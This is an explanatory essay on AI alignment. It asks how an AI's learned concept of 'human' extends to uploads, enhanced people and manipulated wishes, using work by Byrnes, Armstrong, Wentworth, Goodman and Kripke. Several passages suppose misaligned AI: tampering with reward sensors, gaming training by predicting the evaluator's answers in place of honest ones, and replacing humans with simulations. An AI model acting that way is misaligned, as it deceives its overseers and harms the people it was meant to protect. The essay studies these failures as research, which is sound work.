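# How an AI's learned concept of "human" should extend to uploads, enhanced people and other new cases

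## What does it mean for an AI to aim at a concept like "human"?

An AI system can learn the concept "human" from examples, much as a child does. Its designers may want it not only to recognise humans in pictures, but also to protect them or give them what they want. The concept is then part of a goal, and what it covers matters a great deal. The examples all show ordinary people, but future cases may include computer copies of human brains, people with heavily altered bodies and minds, and people whose wishes an AI helped to form. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, study how a learned concept extends to such cases and how it should.

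### From labelled videos to a goal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on designs that would learn roughly as a brain does, has sketched a simple way to give an AI a goal of this kind, using "human flourishing" as his example. He thinks the method is poor but not hopeless. It is a good starting point because every step is explicit.

The system begins with a world model, a large learned structure that it uses to predict what it will see and hear. The parts of this structure have no labels, but a system that has learned from a great deal of human language will have formed some internal pattern for human flourishing, because it needs one to understand what people mean by the words. The designers want to find that pattern and attach the goal to it, so they show the system many YouTube videos. People label the videos second by second, marking the moments when someone on screen is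 flourishing or when someone says "human flourishing". A classifier, a program that learns to sort its inputs into kinds, then learns to predict these labels from the system's internal activity. If this goes well, the classifier ends up responding most strongly to the system's own concept of human flourishing, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom.

The designers then stop supplying labels, freeze the classifier so that it learns nothing more, and deploy the system. Each plan the system considers is a pattern of internal activity like any other, and the frozen classifier scores it. That score is the reward, so the system pursues high-scoring plans and drops the rest. The goal refers to a concept in the system's learned model of the world, called the target concept, rather than to a written definition of flourishing.

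Companies that train chatbots use a similar method. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. That second model evaluates the finished answer, whereas Byrnes's classifier evaluates the plan while the system is still considering it. Byrnes proposes his scheme only for brain-like systems and doubts that it is of much relevance to very different ones.

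Using labelled examples to point an AI at a concept it has learned lets the designer choose the target. A reward written by hand has to rely on something a simple program can detect, such as points in a game. Evolution was similarly limited to signals such as the taste of sugar. Nobody knows how to write a program that detects flourishing, but a designer could label examples of it instead. In principle this works for any concept, provided that the system holds it as a single concept and people can find enough concrete instances to label.

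Byrnes argues that such a system would not cheat by persuading itself that everyone is flourishing. He compares it to someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person would not try to make himself believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by his present values, and the real moon would still be gone. This seems right, but the system would protect only the concept it actually has. If the labels had taught the classifier to respond to people *saying* "human flourishing" in videos, which Byrnes concedes could happen, the system would hold on to that target just as firmly.

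The drawback is that nobody can foresee what pursuing the concept will lead to. Inside the system, "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and no future world will match all of them perfectly. A powerful system will look for the best match it can bring about, which may be something strange. It might prevent people and their societies from ever changing again, since every change makes the match a little worse. In Byrnes's most vivid example, it wipes out actual humans in favour of an endless, modified game of The Sims, a video game in which players run the daily lives of simulated characters. The game is probably a bad match for human flourishing, but it only has to be a better match than anything the system could feasibly do with real people.

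Byrnes does not predict this outcome. He thinks human extinction and a very good future are both possible, and he knows of no way to narrow the range. But the problem in the example is that the system settles whether a game character counts, even slightly, as a flourishing human, though the people who labelled the videos never had to consider that question.

### Where the examples stop

The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples come. In Byrnes's scheme, it is roughly the part of human life that people film and post online. The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. Two systems can agree on every example in the training distribution and still have concepts with different extensions, just as two people can agree about every animal they have met and then disagree about how to classify a platypus.

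An edge case has some, but not all, of the features that always occurred together in training. Everyone in the videos has a human body, a living brain, human parents, a childhood, and a mind that other people can talk to. A game character that could hold a real conversation would have part of the last feature and none of the others. A woman in a hat that no labeller ever saw is new to the system, but she isn't an edge case, because she still has every feature on which her humanity might depend. Several ways of extending the concept to an edge case may fit all the training examples equally well. This is called underdetermination, and each of these ways is a candidate extension of the concept.

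People have had to revise their own concepts when new cases appeared. The short primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart. The definition was clear and easy to check, and it matched the other signs of death, since the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that kept the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People changed the definition to brain death and kept "clinical death" as a name for the old condition. They will have to change it again if someone learns to rebuild a damaged brain.

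### Splintering and extrapolation

One of the primer's authors, Stuart Armstrong, supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem. He is a mathematician and philosopher, formerly at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the OECD's contributor profile *Stuart Armstrong* credits him with originating the value extrapolation approach to alignment. With Rebecca Gorman, another of the primer's authors, he separates four ideas that he had earlier run together:

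- *Model splintering* happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. "Death means a stopped heart" splintered when heart surgery arrived.
- *Value splintering* happens when a goal, reward or preference becomes invalid because of model splintering. An AI that is to reduce carbon dioxide, and gets its reward from a network of sensors, has a sensible goal until it finds that it can tamper with the sensors.
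- *Concept extrapolation* is the repair for model splintering. It extends a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.
- *Value extrapolation* is concept extrapolation where the concept in question is itself a value, a preference, a reward function or a goal.

According to Franklin and colleagues, nearly any concept can splinter, because all human concepts outside mathematics stand for collections of correlated features. When those correlations fail, the label no longer fits.

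The oldest of the four terms is model splintering, which dates from 2020, and it came with some mathematics. Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts that opens with the 2020 essay, writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is valid, and Q is a probability distribution that links some features to others. A refined model M* covers at least the same ground and does better by some standard, often because it draws finer distinctions. A map q takes the refined environments that the old model already covered back to their coarser versions. Now let R be a reward on the old model. A reward R* on the new model is a *refactoring* of R if

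R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every such environment e*. In words, the new reward must agree with the old one wherever the old one applied.

Suppose the old model has the single feature "human" and the reward R counts humans. The refined model replaces that feature with two, "living human body" and "human mind". Counting bodies and counting minds give the same total in every environment the old model covered, so both counts are refactorings of R. The totals differ once there is a human mind without a living body. On Armstrong's definition, R has splintered when it has natural refactorings that differ from one another in the new model. The definition needs the word "natural" because otherwise one could always produce a rival reward by counting every human except one particular man, and every reward would splinter all the time. Armstrong defines the word somewhat loosely, in terms of simplicity and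 how much error one will accept, so splintering is better treated as a matter of degree.

Splintering overlaps heavily with what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, in which a system meets data unlike its training data. The primer treats splintering as a variant of distribution shift, but the two are not quite the same. If a classifier has seen only black cats and white dogs, a white cat takes it outside its training distribution but leaves its set of features unchanged. Conversely, if an AI works out a new theory of physics, its concept of "human" may splinter although nothing outside the AI has changed. Byrnes's frozen classifier is vulnerable to both problems, because new kinds of being may appear in the world, and the world model it depends on may also drift until the classifier responds to something arbitrary.

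After 2020 Armstrong turned from how concepts break down to how to repair them. In episode *18* (2022) of AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research, he discussed concept extrapolation through modest examples: what happens to "mass" when one learns special relativity, and whether a picture of an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread contains a hot dog. The introduction to the sequence of posts *Concept Extrapolation* gives a more extreme example, defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields, and adds that people can extrapolate concepts to a certain degree but an aligned AI would need more of this skill. The primer followed in 2023. In August 2026, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposed a programme to build the skill into AI systems deliberately. By then Armstrong was calling it value generalisation.

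### Why a goal cannot just drop the concept

Concepts used only to describe the world can be revised or discarded. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a special life force, and science improved both times. An AI that aims only at accurate predictions may treat "human" the same way. It may use the concept for a while and later, with enough computing power, model the world directly as atoms, and its predictions need not become less accurate.

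An AI that discarded the concept "human" would damage any goal that relies on it. Armstrong argues that a system told to avoid human suffering cannot discard "suffering" as science discarded the life force, and has to redefine and extend the concept instead. The same holds for "human". Suppose a system's goal is to protect humans, and its best model of the world now contains only quantum fields. Some pattern in the fields, or some mixture of patterns, has to take over the role that "human" used to play. If nothing does, the goal no longer ranks one future above another. Alternatively, the old classifier stays connected and keeps producing scores for a world model it no longer fits, which is arguably worse because the system will act on them.

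Descriptive concepts and goal concepts also differ in how their errors are found. A bad descriptive concept leads to bad predictions, which observation can show to be wrong. Armstrong accepts that an AI with unlimited observation and computation could get these concepts right. He denies that this would settle what its goal concepts should cover, because that requires moral choices that observation alone does not supply. For example, complete measurements of a computer copy of a brain would not determine whether "protect humans" ought to include it.

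People do sometimes let a value concept go, so the contrast is a little less clean than it sounds. Honour was once, for many, a single thing worth dying for. It has since split into several narrower ideas, and it is hard to say what an old commitment to honour now requires. But people who gave up on honour did so largely because they changed their minds about what mattered, not because the concept predicted badly. An AI that dropped "human" from its goal because describing the world in terms of atoms gives better predictions would be making a moral decision for a non-moral reason.

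There is also reason to expect an AI among people to keep some concept of "human", even if only for description, because it has to understand what people say and they use the word often. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI could understand very well how people use the word while its goal depended on something else. Armstrong draws a similar distinction between an AI that knows which course people would think best and one that follows that course.

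### The cases in question

Four kinds of edge case put the most strain on goals such as "protect humans" and "give humans what they want".

An upload, or whole-brain emulation, is software that reproduces in detail how a particular person's brain works. It would carry on that person's memories and character without the body.

A simulated person also runs on a computer and resembles a person, but it isn't a copy of anyone, so it has no human past.

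An enhanced person starts out as an ordinary human and changes through implants, drugs or altered genes, perhaps until they have little of what the training examples had in common.

A manipulated preference is a sincere wish that an AI caused and that the person would not have had if the AI had left them alone. The uncertain word in "what the human wants" is "wants" in this case, since the person is clearly human.

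## Why do ordinary examples leave the edge cases open?

Uploads, simulated people, heavily enhanced people and AI-shaped wishes are all missing from the training examples. That alone would not be a problem, any more than it was for the woman in the unfamiliar hat. The difficulty comes from a pattern in the ordinary examples, which a short argument brings out:

1. Training constrains a learned concept only through the examples, so any concept that gives every example its correct label will pass.
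2. In the examples of "human", the features on which being human might depend always occur together.
3. An edge case has some of these features and lacks others.
4. So there are candidate extensions that agree about every example and disagree about the edge case.
5. The examples therefore do not settle whether the edge case is human. If the system arrives at an answer, something other than the examples supplied it.

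Critics mostly attack premise 1, because no real learner treats every concept that fits the data as equally good. The conclusion also does not imply that the system will fail on new cases. A trained classifier returns a score for an upload just as it does for an ordinary person, and that score may be correct.

The same argument applies to "what the human wants". In ordinary life, the wish a person has today is usually also the wish they would have had if no AI had interfered. A system could learn "satisfy people's present wishes" or "satisfy the wishes people would have had without me", and no ordinary example would separate the two. They come apart once the system can shape wishes. (Working out what people want from how they behave is underdetermined in other ways too, even with no AI involved.)

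### A toy case with four features

Suppose a system describes everything by four yes/no features, in this order: a body of human cells, birth from human parents, human-like mental organisation, and memories of a human childhood. Its training examples are only ordinary adults (yes, yes, yes, yes), labelled "human", and things like chairs and trees (no, no, no, no), labelled "not human".

Four yes/no features allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the training data contains only two of them. A candidate extension has to label each of the other 14 as human or not human. Any set of labels for those 14 fits the training data, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 candidate extensions.

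An upload has the combination (no, no, yes, yes). Each candidate that classifies it as human can be paired with one that classifies it as not human and labels the other fifteen combinations identically. So exactly half of the candidates, 8,192, classify the upload as human. More examples of adults and chairs would not change this number, because they would only repeat combinations that are already labeled.

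Infants are a less typical example because they have no childhood memories yet, which makes them (yes, yes, yes, no). Labelling them as human removes every candidate that excludes them and leaves 8,192. Of those, 4,096 classify the upload as human, which is still half. The system has learned that childhood memories are not necessary for being human, but when all labellings are weighted equally, the label of one combination carries no information about any other.

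A learner can only get beyond its examples if it finds some candidates more plausible than others to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this exact. For two candidate extensions A and B and training examples D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side gives the odds between A and B after training. The middle bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly A and B predicted the examples. The last bracket gives the odds before training, which come from the learner's prior. If A and B assign the same label to every example, they predict the labels equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the learner's prior makes "has a human body" three times as likely as "has a human mind" to be what the label means, it will still be three times as likely after ten billion such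 examples.

However, the choice of examples can itself be evidence when labellers could have included a case and didn't. If uploads were common, and labellers who set out to collect all sorts of humans never included one, a system could reasonably infer that the labellers don't count uploads as human. But while no uploads exist, labellers can't include them, so their absence isn't evidence either way.

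### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called his version of this problem the new riddle of induction. Given some future time *t*, a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, these emeralds confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

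We can't rule out "grue" on the grounds that its definition mentions a time, because whether a word's definition does so depends on which words a language treats as basic. Suppose a language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", which covers things examined before *t* that are blue and all other things that are green. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen", which mentions a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning can pick out "green" as the legitimate word.

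Goodman's own answer was that "green" beats "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in a great many past predictions and have hardly ever relied on "grue". Another article, *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that this answer is inadequate too. Even if Goodman was right, entrenchment would not help much with uploads, because people have always talked and made predictions about both human bodies and human minds, so neither set of terms is clearly better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither has the better entrenched terms, Goodman holds that neither should be carried over to new cases.

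Saul Kripke gave a more radical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) summarises. A woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past use. Every sum she had done before fits both rules. The sceptic grants her perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind, then asks which fact about her made it true that she meant addition.

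Goodman asked which hypothesis the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts that there was any fact for the evidence to support. Kripke considers several replies, including appeals to the woman's dispositions to answer in certain ways and to the greater simplicity of addition, and rejects them all on the sceptic's behalf. But he calls the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable", and looks for an account of meaning that avoids it.

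Kripke's puzzle applies less to the AI than to the people who labelled its examples. Anyone can run a trained classifier on a description of an upload and see the score. Designers who dislike the score may hope to settle the matter by asking what the labellers meant by "human" all along, but the labellers' past use of the word is consistent with several answers. Schoolchildren learn a procedure for "plus" that they can apply to numbers of any size, whereas "human" has no such procedure. One can therefore be confident that people mean addition by "plus" and still suspect that ordinary use of "human" never settled whether uploads count.

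### Networks that differed only by chance

Machine-learning researchers have run into this problem in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They compare it to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

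The team, most of them at Google, trained the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in training. The copies scored about the same on ordinary tests, but their results diverged on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

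D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. Their example of the familiar kind is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the training labels, so every well-trained copy would be expected to use them. In an underspecified pipeline, a network that has learned the right thing can do as well in training as any other, but the pipeline may return a different one.

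These results show that standard engineering produced models that agreed in training and disagreed afterwards, and that trivial choices could decide which model the engineers got. Today's models are far larger, and the results do not show how one of them would treat an upload. The experimenters who ran the stress tests also knew which answers were right, but developers lack that knowledge for edge cases of "human". If a developer trains ten copies of a system and finds that six count uploads as human and four do not, the developer has found the ambiguity but still cannot tell which copies to keep.

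### Goals that look the same in training

Unlike a classifier, which only gives labels, an AI with a goal acts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem for goals. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes, but one of its results holds for training in general.

In this model, the AI is an agent that chooses policies, rules for deciding what to do given what it observes. A utility function U scores the results and serves as the training objective. Each way the environment can vary is a distribution, and developers can train only on some set S of these distributions.

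- *Goal-environment ambiguity*: the training environment is ambiguous between U and another utility function Ũ if, on every distribution in S, both have the same set of optimal policies.
- *Substantial divergence*: Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad by the standard of U.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: an agent performs optimally by the standard of U throughout training, but on new distributions it competently pursues some other Ũ and does very badly by the standard of U.

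Two goals can be ambiguous even if they score the same outcome differently, because ambiguity requires only that the same behaviour be best for both. Let U count living human bodies and Ũ count human minds, as in the splintering example. The same policies are best for both until minds can exist without bodies. Suppose an agent then has to divide a limited supply of electricity between hospitals and computers that run uploads, and the same amount of power sustains many more minds on the computers than in the hospitals. An agent that maximises Ũ sends all the power to the computers, and the patients die.

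Suppose training may output any agent that performs optimally on S by the standard of U, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ. Then, according to the lemma, training may output an agent that misgeneralises. To prove this, consider an agent that pursues Ũ with perfect competence everywhere. Its policies are optimal for Ũ on the training distributions, and because of the ambiguity they are also optimal for U there, so training may output this agent. But on some distribution outside S, its policies are very bad by the standard of U.

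The result assumes that the agents are perfect optimisers, which no real system is. More importantly, it assumes that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of the agents that do perfectly on S. This is why the lemma contains the word "may" and gives no probabilities. It would not apply to a training method that reliably favoured the intended goal.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out model splintering. And an outcome can be "very bad by the standard of U" only if U assigns values to the new situations. Developers who have never thought about uploads may have no such U. Training could then still produce either the body-counter or the mind-counter, but nobody would yet have settled which was the mistake.

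More careful labelling does not remove the risk. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and all her training labels are accurate. The system may learn to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both predictions match the labels in training, but they differ on code with bugs too subtle for her to find. A system trained on labels for "human" could likewise learn "whatever a labeller would call human", and it would then count a simulated character as human if the character could convince a labeller.

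### Does simplicity break the tie?

The main objection to all this is that real learners are not indifferent. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1988) gives a small example. Some data, such as F(4) = 8 and F(9) = 18, fit the hypothesis F(x) = 2x. They fit

F(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 9)

equally well, because the added part is zero at 1, 3, 4 and 9. At x = 2 the first formula gives 4 and the second gives −10. Nobody would bet on −10, because the first formula is simpler and less contrived.

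The objection is right about most of the 16,384 labellings in the toy case, which are as contrived as Harman's long formula. One of them, for example, counts a being with human parents as human only if it lacks a human body or has all four features. A learner that prefers simple rules will reject nearly all of these contrived labellings, and without some such preference it could hardly generalise.

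The few rules that fit the ordinary examples still give different answers in the edge cases. The simplest rules use one feature each. Examples of infants labelled human eliminate the one based on childhood memories, which leaves those based on body, parents and mind. A learner that allows somewhat more complex rules might also consider ones that join two features with "and" or "or".

| Rules the learner considers | Fit adults, chairs and infants | Call an upload human |
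|---|---|---|
| Every possible labelling | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| One feature | 3 | 1 |
| One feature, or two joined by "and" or "or" | 12 | 6 |

If the learner gives equal weight to each rule it considers, the probability that an upload is human is one third with the one-feature rules and one half with the longer list. A slightly different standard of simplicity changes the probability, and the designers may not know which standard their system uses.

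Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. Harman's first formula needs fewer symbols than his second, but anyone could make the second shorter by using a single letter to stand for it. The same goes for "green" and "grue". An AI's vocabulary consists of the features in its world model. If a system represents human bodies by one compact feature and human minds by many scattered ones, "has a human body" will be the simpler rule for that system. For a system that learned mainly from conversations, "has a human mind" might be simpler. Some researchers expect different learners to arrive at the same features because of how the world is structured, an idea known as natural abstraction. If that held for "human", designers could at least predict which extension they would get.

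Harman also asks why simplicity should be a sign of truth. Scientists can mostly leave this question to philosophers, because they can measure F(2). There is no such check for goal concepts. If a system excludes uploads because "has a body" is a short rule, no observation will correct it. Simplicity may therefore explain why a system extends "human" as it does, but it gives no reason to think the extension is right.

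Armstrong remarked on AXRP that an old physical concept often has one clear successor but that other concepts have several, so physics can make the problem look easier than it is. The everyday idea of temperature, as in calling a day hot, has two successors: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and how warm or cold something feels. A physicist can keep both concepts, but an AI that has to protect humans needs to know what to do when protecting bodies means switching off minds.

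### When the wrong reading fits better

So far the rival interpretations have fitted the data equally well, but in Armstrong's example of the happy videos, the unintended one fits better. Designers train an AI on videos of happy people, perhaps with videos of sad people that earn a lower reward. They intend the goal "make people happy", but the AI could instead conclude that the goal is to make videos like these. A powerful AI with that goal might fill the universe with footage of smiling faces. Armstrong holds that the video interpretation is always the best explanation of the training data, because it fits them perfectly.

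The labels can favour the video reading over the intended one if some of the people on screen are acting. A miserable man who smiles convincingly gets the label "happy". The video reading predicts this label, but under "make people happy" the label is a mistake. Suppose 10 videos in 1,000 show such actors. The video reading predicts all 1,000 labels with certainty. The intended reading, even if it allows for a 1 per cent error rate, gives this exact set of labels a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. The likelihood ratio is then roughly 2 × 10²⁴ to 1 in favour of the video reading. Doubling the number of videos at the same error rate squares this ratio, so more data of the same kind makes the problem worse, as with the surgeons' ink. Friedl and colleagues prove something similar for honesty, again under idealised conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn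 to predict, then every fully capable agent will give the evaluator's answers instead of its own honest ones.

Armstrong accepts that the video reading ranks first in probability or simplicity, but he thinks the intended reading, "make people happy", is close behind. A good world model includes the people behind the videos, who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, so an AI that has one can easily find this hypothesis. It ranks well above arbitrary ones, such as a goal that concerns stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Designers could then rule out the video reading, which he considers relatively easy, and the next candidate would be more or less what they wanted, without their ever having to write down a definition of humans or happiness. He calls this a strong belief and says he has not proved it.

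He is probably right about people and videos, since a system that predicts human behaviour well needs some representation of humans. But he adds the condition that the world does not change too much, and uploads may well break that condition. Once the designers have ruled out the videos as the goal, several readings still fit the footage equally well. The goal might cover only people with living bodies, or it might cover human minds whatever they run on. It might be happiness as people would have understood it on their own, or it might include whatever the AI has taught them to enjoy. Telling the system that the goal is the people rather than the footage does not settle which of these readings it should use.

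## Is there a natural boundary around "human" that a good learner would find?

So far, the choice between candidate extensions has depended only on the examples and the learner's own preferences. It might also depend on natural divisions in the world. Gold's atomic number distinguished it from everything else before anyone had a word for it. If "human" is like "gold", a few ordinary examples could lead a learner to a boundary that already exists, and that boundary would settle whether uploads count as human.

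### Information repeated in many places

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea furthest. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he splits it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information about it that matters far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
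- *Convergence*: many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth thinks the concepts "tree" and "car" work in much the same way.

The mathematical version relies on latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain the observed data in a model. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives an example with two kinds of flower. A red plant must be a tulip, and a plant over 1.5 metres tall must be a sunflower. Either colour or height is enough to identify the species, and the species accounts for the whole connection between colour and height.

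Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make this exact. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). To someone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

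The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and two distant chunks have nothing else in common.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half holds because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so given Bob's latent, hers is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Bob's latent must determine hers. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

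The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. She can nearly always tell from the second batch which side won the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty). The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

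### What the theory predicts for "human"

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay on the same theory, applies it to dogs. Any random set of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs gives about the same estimate of dogs' general properties, and two such sets are roughly independent given those properties, so the properties are a natural latent. The same should hold for people. A system that learns about many humans should form a summary of human anatomy, behaviour and life history that translates into the one people have. This would rule out nearly all the contrived labellings in the four-feature example.

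The theorem does not settle the hard cases, such as uploads. Let X₁ record whether a being has a living human body and X₂ whether it has a human mind. The two always agree for ordinary people and chairs, so a latent for bodies and a latent for minds are both natural, and each translates perfectly into the other. But the theorem guarantees this translation only for cases to which the shared model gives some probability. If Alice's and Bob's models both leave out uploads, Alice can go by bodies and Bob by minds without contradicting the theorem, and they would then disagree about the first upload.

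Telling them that uploads are possible barely helps. Suppose one thing in a million is an upload and the rest are half ordinary people and half chairs. Both latents still satisfy mediation exactly. Knowing whether something has a human body leaves about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about whether it has a human mind, and vice versa. That is nearly 3,000 times less than the uncertainty in Carol's example, so by the theory's measure the concepts are practically the same, though they disagree about every upload. If people, chairs and uploads were equally common, the uncertainty would rise to about 0.67 bits and neither latent would come close to being natural over these two observations. We could then tell from the mathematics that the old concept had split, but not which of the resulting concepts a goal should use.

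In the discussion beneath *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. On his view, a mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but there is no continuum of natural concepts that are almost "tree". If there were, he argues, one person could hardly learn what another means by a word from a handful of examples. He compares concepts to groupings of points on a chart, where an algorithm might reasonably find six clusters, or three, or two, but not a smooth range of groupings in between.

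If he is right, designers face a short list of candidates instead of thousands. But they still have to choose among them, as the chart shows by having several good groupings. Wentworth accepts that a mind's values affect which of the available abstractions it uses: an alien that cared about nothing on Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees. When the concept is part of a goal, designers need to get this choice right.

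### Do different learners converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that, in practice, different learners mostly converge on the same concepts. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. Neural networks contain what look like representations of human concepts. Engineers have merged separately trained networks, and a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks develop largely similar internal representations.

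Several smaller results are easier to assess:

- Wentworth tested abstractability on a randomly generated network of variables. Two distant regions of 110 variables each shared information with only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. That supports the first of his three claims but not the second, since people have no everyday concepts for pieces of a random network.
- *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined BERT and ELMo, two early language models. The method trains a yes/no classifier on a model's internal activity but forces it to sort the inputs into unlabelled subclasses along the way. Some of the resulting subclasses corresponded closely to a familiar distinction, whether a name refers to a person.
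- A commenter on Wentworth's post cites a 2011 brain-imaging experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell tools from dwellings using the brain activity of all participants but one as they read words. It then had to classify the remaining participant's brain activity as that person looked at drawings. This worked reliably for 8 of 12 participants.

The same commenter also gives an example that points the other way. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge. Both groups had human brains and knew about islands and stars, but their work had given them different concepts.

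The evidence makes it fairly likely that a capable AI would have a concept close to "human", particularly if it had learned from human text. It gives little indication of how the AI would classify edge cases such as uploads, because learners that agree on ordinary cases can still diverge on unusual ones, as D'Amour's networks did. A test of convergence would have to include edge cases before designers could use it to predict how an AI would classify them.

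*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. The first could be true without the second, since learners might converge for some other reason, such as similar training. The reviewers were also worried that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth replied that he had evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis and was still working out the details.

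### Do words attach to natural boundaries?

Even if a learner's concept of "human" were uncertain, the word might still have a definite meaning for the learner to discover. The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world helps to fix what words mean. Hilary Putnam had argued that one can reinterpret the words of a consistent theory in very different ways and still make the theory true, a problem that resembles the "quus" puzzle. Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, and that a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit with how people use it. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. On this view, "green" means green and not grue because green is the more natural property, even though both fit past use.

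Lewis's idea also offers an answer to Harman's worry that simplicity depends on vocabulary, which is to measure simplicity in a vocabulary of natural properties. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are roughly those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. But "has a living human body" and "has a human mind" would both need very long definitions in terms of particles, and nobody knows which is shorter. If they fit people's use of "human" about equally well and are about equally natural, it is indeterminate which one the word refers to. Reference magnetism is therefore good at ruling out properties like "grue" but gives little help in choosing between two fairly natural candidates.

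Saul Kripke and Putnam held, more specifically, that people attach words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold", to samples, and that each word applies to whatever has the same hidden structure as its samples. In Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam says that the liquid isn't water, and wasn't in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference.

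For "human", this view takes ordinary people as the samples, and the underlying feature they share is their biological species. Newborns and people in a coma belong to that species. An upload doesn't, so on this view it isn't human however well it talks, just as fool's gold isn't gold even though it looks like it.

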